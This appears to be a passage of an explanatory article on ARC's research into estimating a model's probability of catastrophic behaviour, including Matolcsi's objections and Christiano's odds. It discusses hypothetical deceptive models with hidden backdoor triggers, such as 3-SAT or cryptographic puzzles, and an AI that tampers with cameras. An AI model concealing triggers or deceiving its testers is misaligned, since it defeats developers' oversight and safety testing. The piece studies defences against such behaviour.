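Each variable is true or false, and $\lnot$ means "not". The formula is true if at least one item in every bracket is true. The *3-SAT* problem is to find out whether any combination of values makes such a formula true. Researchers widely believe that it takes too long to solve in the worst case. A model could use a large formula of this kind as its trigger and misbehave only when the input makes the formula true.

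A random input makes each bracket true with probability 7/8. If we treat the brackets as independent, the whole formula is true with probability $(7/8)^3$, or about 0.67. The true probability is 0.625, because 20 of the 32 possible inputs make the formula true. The estimate is slightly too high because no two of these brackets can be false at the same time. We can improve such estimates by looking for structure, such as a variable that appears in many brackets with the same sign.

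For large formulas, even the best available estimate may never be correct. Suppose a formula has $N$ possible inputs and is equally likely to have no trigger or exactly one. If nobody can tell which, the sensible estimate of the probability that a random input is a trigger is $1/(2N)$. The true probability is either 0 or $1/N$, so the estimate is always wrong. It also can't serve as a certificate, because it doesn't show that the trigger is absent or put a reliable limit on its probability.

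The estimate can be much worse if somebody designed the formula around a known solution. For 1,000 brackets, the presumption of independence gives a probability of about $10^{-58}$. If the formula has 100 variables, that one solution makes the true probability at least $2^{-100}$, or about $10^{-30}$, which is about $10^{28}$ times the estimate.

ARC accepts that no method will estimate every such probability accurately. It wants the estimator to use at least as much information as the process that produced the model. If nobody knows whether a trigger exists, the estimate $1/(2N)$ may be good enough. But if training shaped the model around a particular trigger, the training process must have contained information about that trigger, and ARC wants the estimator to use it.

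### Watching the weights change

The finished weights may not reveal how training selected them. Christiano and colleagues show that cryptography could hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection. ARC therefore wants to build the explanation during training, recording each new structure as it is added to the weights.

*Competing with sampling* describes an algorithm that builds an explanation of a network alongside training, using the same random choices and taking about as long. Suppose training generates a huge number of random networks and keeps the one with the most unusual average output. Inspecting the chosen network might not reveal why its average is unusual, but a record of the search would. If building the explanation takes as much compute as training, the total compute doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

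Developers could then train the model to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe. Unlike adversarial training, this would work even if nobody had found any bad inputs. But anyone who downloads a finished model from a stranger has no record of its training, so this approach wouldn't help them.

It is also unclear what the explanation would look like. For AlphaZero, a random seed and a short program containing the rules of chess and the learning algorithm determine the final network, but running that program means repeating the whole training. ARC's tentative idea is to supply longer programs that produce the same network faster, each revealing more of its structure. The researcher who described this idea in 2026 said that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial example, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

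### An estimate for which inputs?

Even a perfect estimate applies only to a particular distribution of inputs. To look for deception, Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution wide enough to give every possible real input some probability. Developers would then check whether the estimated probability of catastrophe was higher than accidents could explain. The definition of catastrophe would have to be very demanding, because the distribution would include many strange inputs on which a harmless model might do something odd.

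Testers could also use another AI system to write realistic test inputs and estimate the chance that it would ever write one that makes the model behave catastrophically. This is better than waiting for such an input to appear. But a deceptive model might misbehave only on an input that the testers don't know, like the solution to the cryptographic puzzle discussed earlier. A wide distribution of inputs would include the solution, but with a probability so small that even a correct estimate would be indistinguishable from zero. Training the model to lower the estimate would have practically no effect on that behaviour, because errors elsewhere in the estimate would be much larger.

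ARC answers that developers need to understand future inputs as well as the model does. If the model predicts a particular input, the input distribution should include it with a realistic probability. But extracting such a prediction from a model that conceals it is a form of eliciting latent knowledge, one of the problems these estimates were meant to help with.

A chatbot's real inputs also can't be described from first principles. Developers have to measure, for example, how often people ask for help with homework. ARC argues that this is compatible with its rule, because training has optimised the model to look good, and possibly to deceive people, but nothing has optimised the world's data in that way. Developers can learn about the inputs from samples as long as they analyse the model itself mechanistically.

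Correlations between inputs are still a problem. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property occurs in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three occurring together is $8 \times 10^{-12}$. If they always occur together, it is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. Examining the weights can't show how correlated the properties are, because that depends on the prompts people write.

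### Objections from a former researcher

That example is one of several from David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from 2023 to early 2025 and left sceptical of its plans. ARC's blog directs readers to his series of posts on the obstacles.

Matolcsi worried mainly about facts that a model simply learns from data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words often appeared together in its training data, and nothing inside the network explains why they did. Some facts of this kind have to be taken as given in any explanation. But if "the model behaves well when asked to" is also treated as a basic fact, the explanation will miss deception. Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which facts can be taken as given and which need to be explained.

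ARC's position has changed since 2025, when it was willing to treat the value of a queen in chess as a basic fact. It now says that an explanation must account for everything that follows from the rules of a well-defined system, including how much a chess program's chances fall when it loses its queen. Only facts about outside data can remain unexplained, and these should be as simple as possible. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. This standard is clearer, but it requires ARC to explain even more.

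Matolcsi also asked how a method would determine which facts to explain first. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A method that rewards deep explanations might produce Newton's theory before it explained anything related to deception. ARC replied in 2026 that it no longer needs to choose. The explanation should record all the structure that training added, and the estimator can work out finer details with more computing time. For a trillion-parameter model, ARC would want a single explanation of roughly the same size.

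Another difficulty is that models act through other agents. We expect food in a shop because the staff are competent and want to stock the shelves, without knowing how they do it. An explanation of an AI system that hires people or builds another AI may have to rely on similar reasoning. But this reasoning can't distinguish a system that protects a diamond from one that tampers with the cameras watching it, because both are competent and want the cameras to show a diamond. ARC acknowledges that its methods would not guarantee the safety of any AI that a model builds.

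Finally, Matolcsi doubts that anyone can reliably estimate the probabilities that matter. Suppose we want to estimate how likely ChatGPT is, when given ten random English words, to write at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". A huge number of unlikely stories could end that way. ARC's usual answer is that the estimate only has to be as good as the model's own knowledge, but after a year at ARC, Matolcsi still couldn't say what that meant in a case like this. The 2026 results don't resolve this objection, since they concern untrained networks.

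### One chance in ten

In 2026 Christiano estimated that ARC had about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI is broadly superhuman. Those goals are to find explanations automatically and efficiently for models trained on real-world data, and to use them to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. Matolcsi's impression in 2025 was that ARC's researchers usually put the chance at 10% to 20%, which he considered much too high.

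Christiano's figure depends on two judgments. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but he gives less than an even chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. Mathematicians have often explained the surprising patterns they discovered, but they found those patterns by hand, and training produces far more complicated ones.

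He regards the work as a backup in case existing safety methods stop working before AI is broadly superhuman, and he puts the chance of them doing so at 20% to 30%. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will lower the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent of its current level, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.
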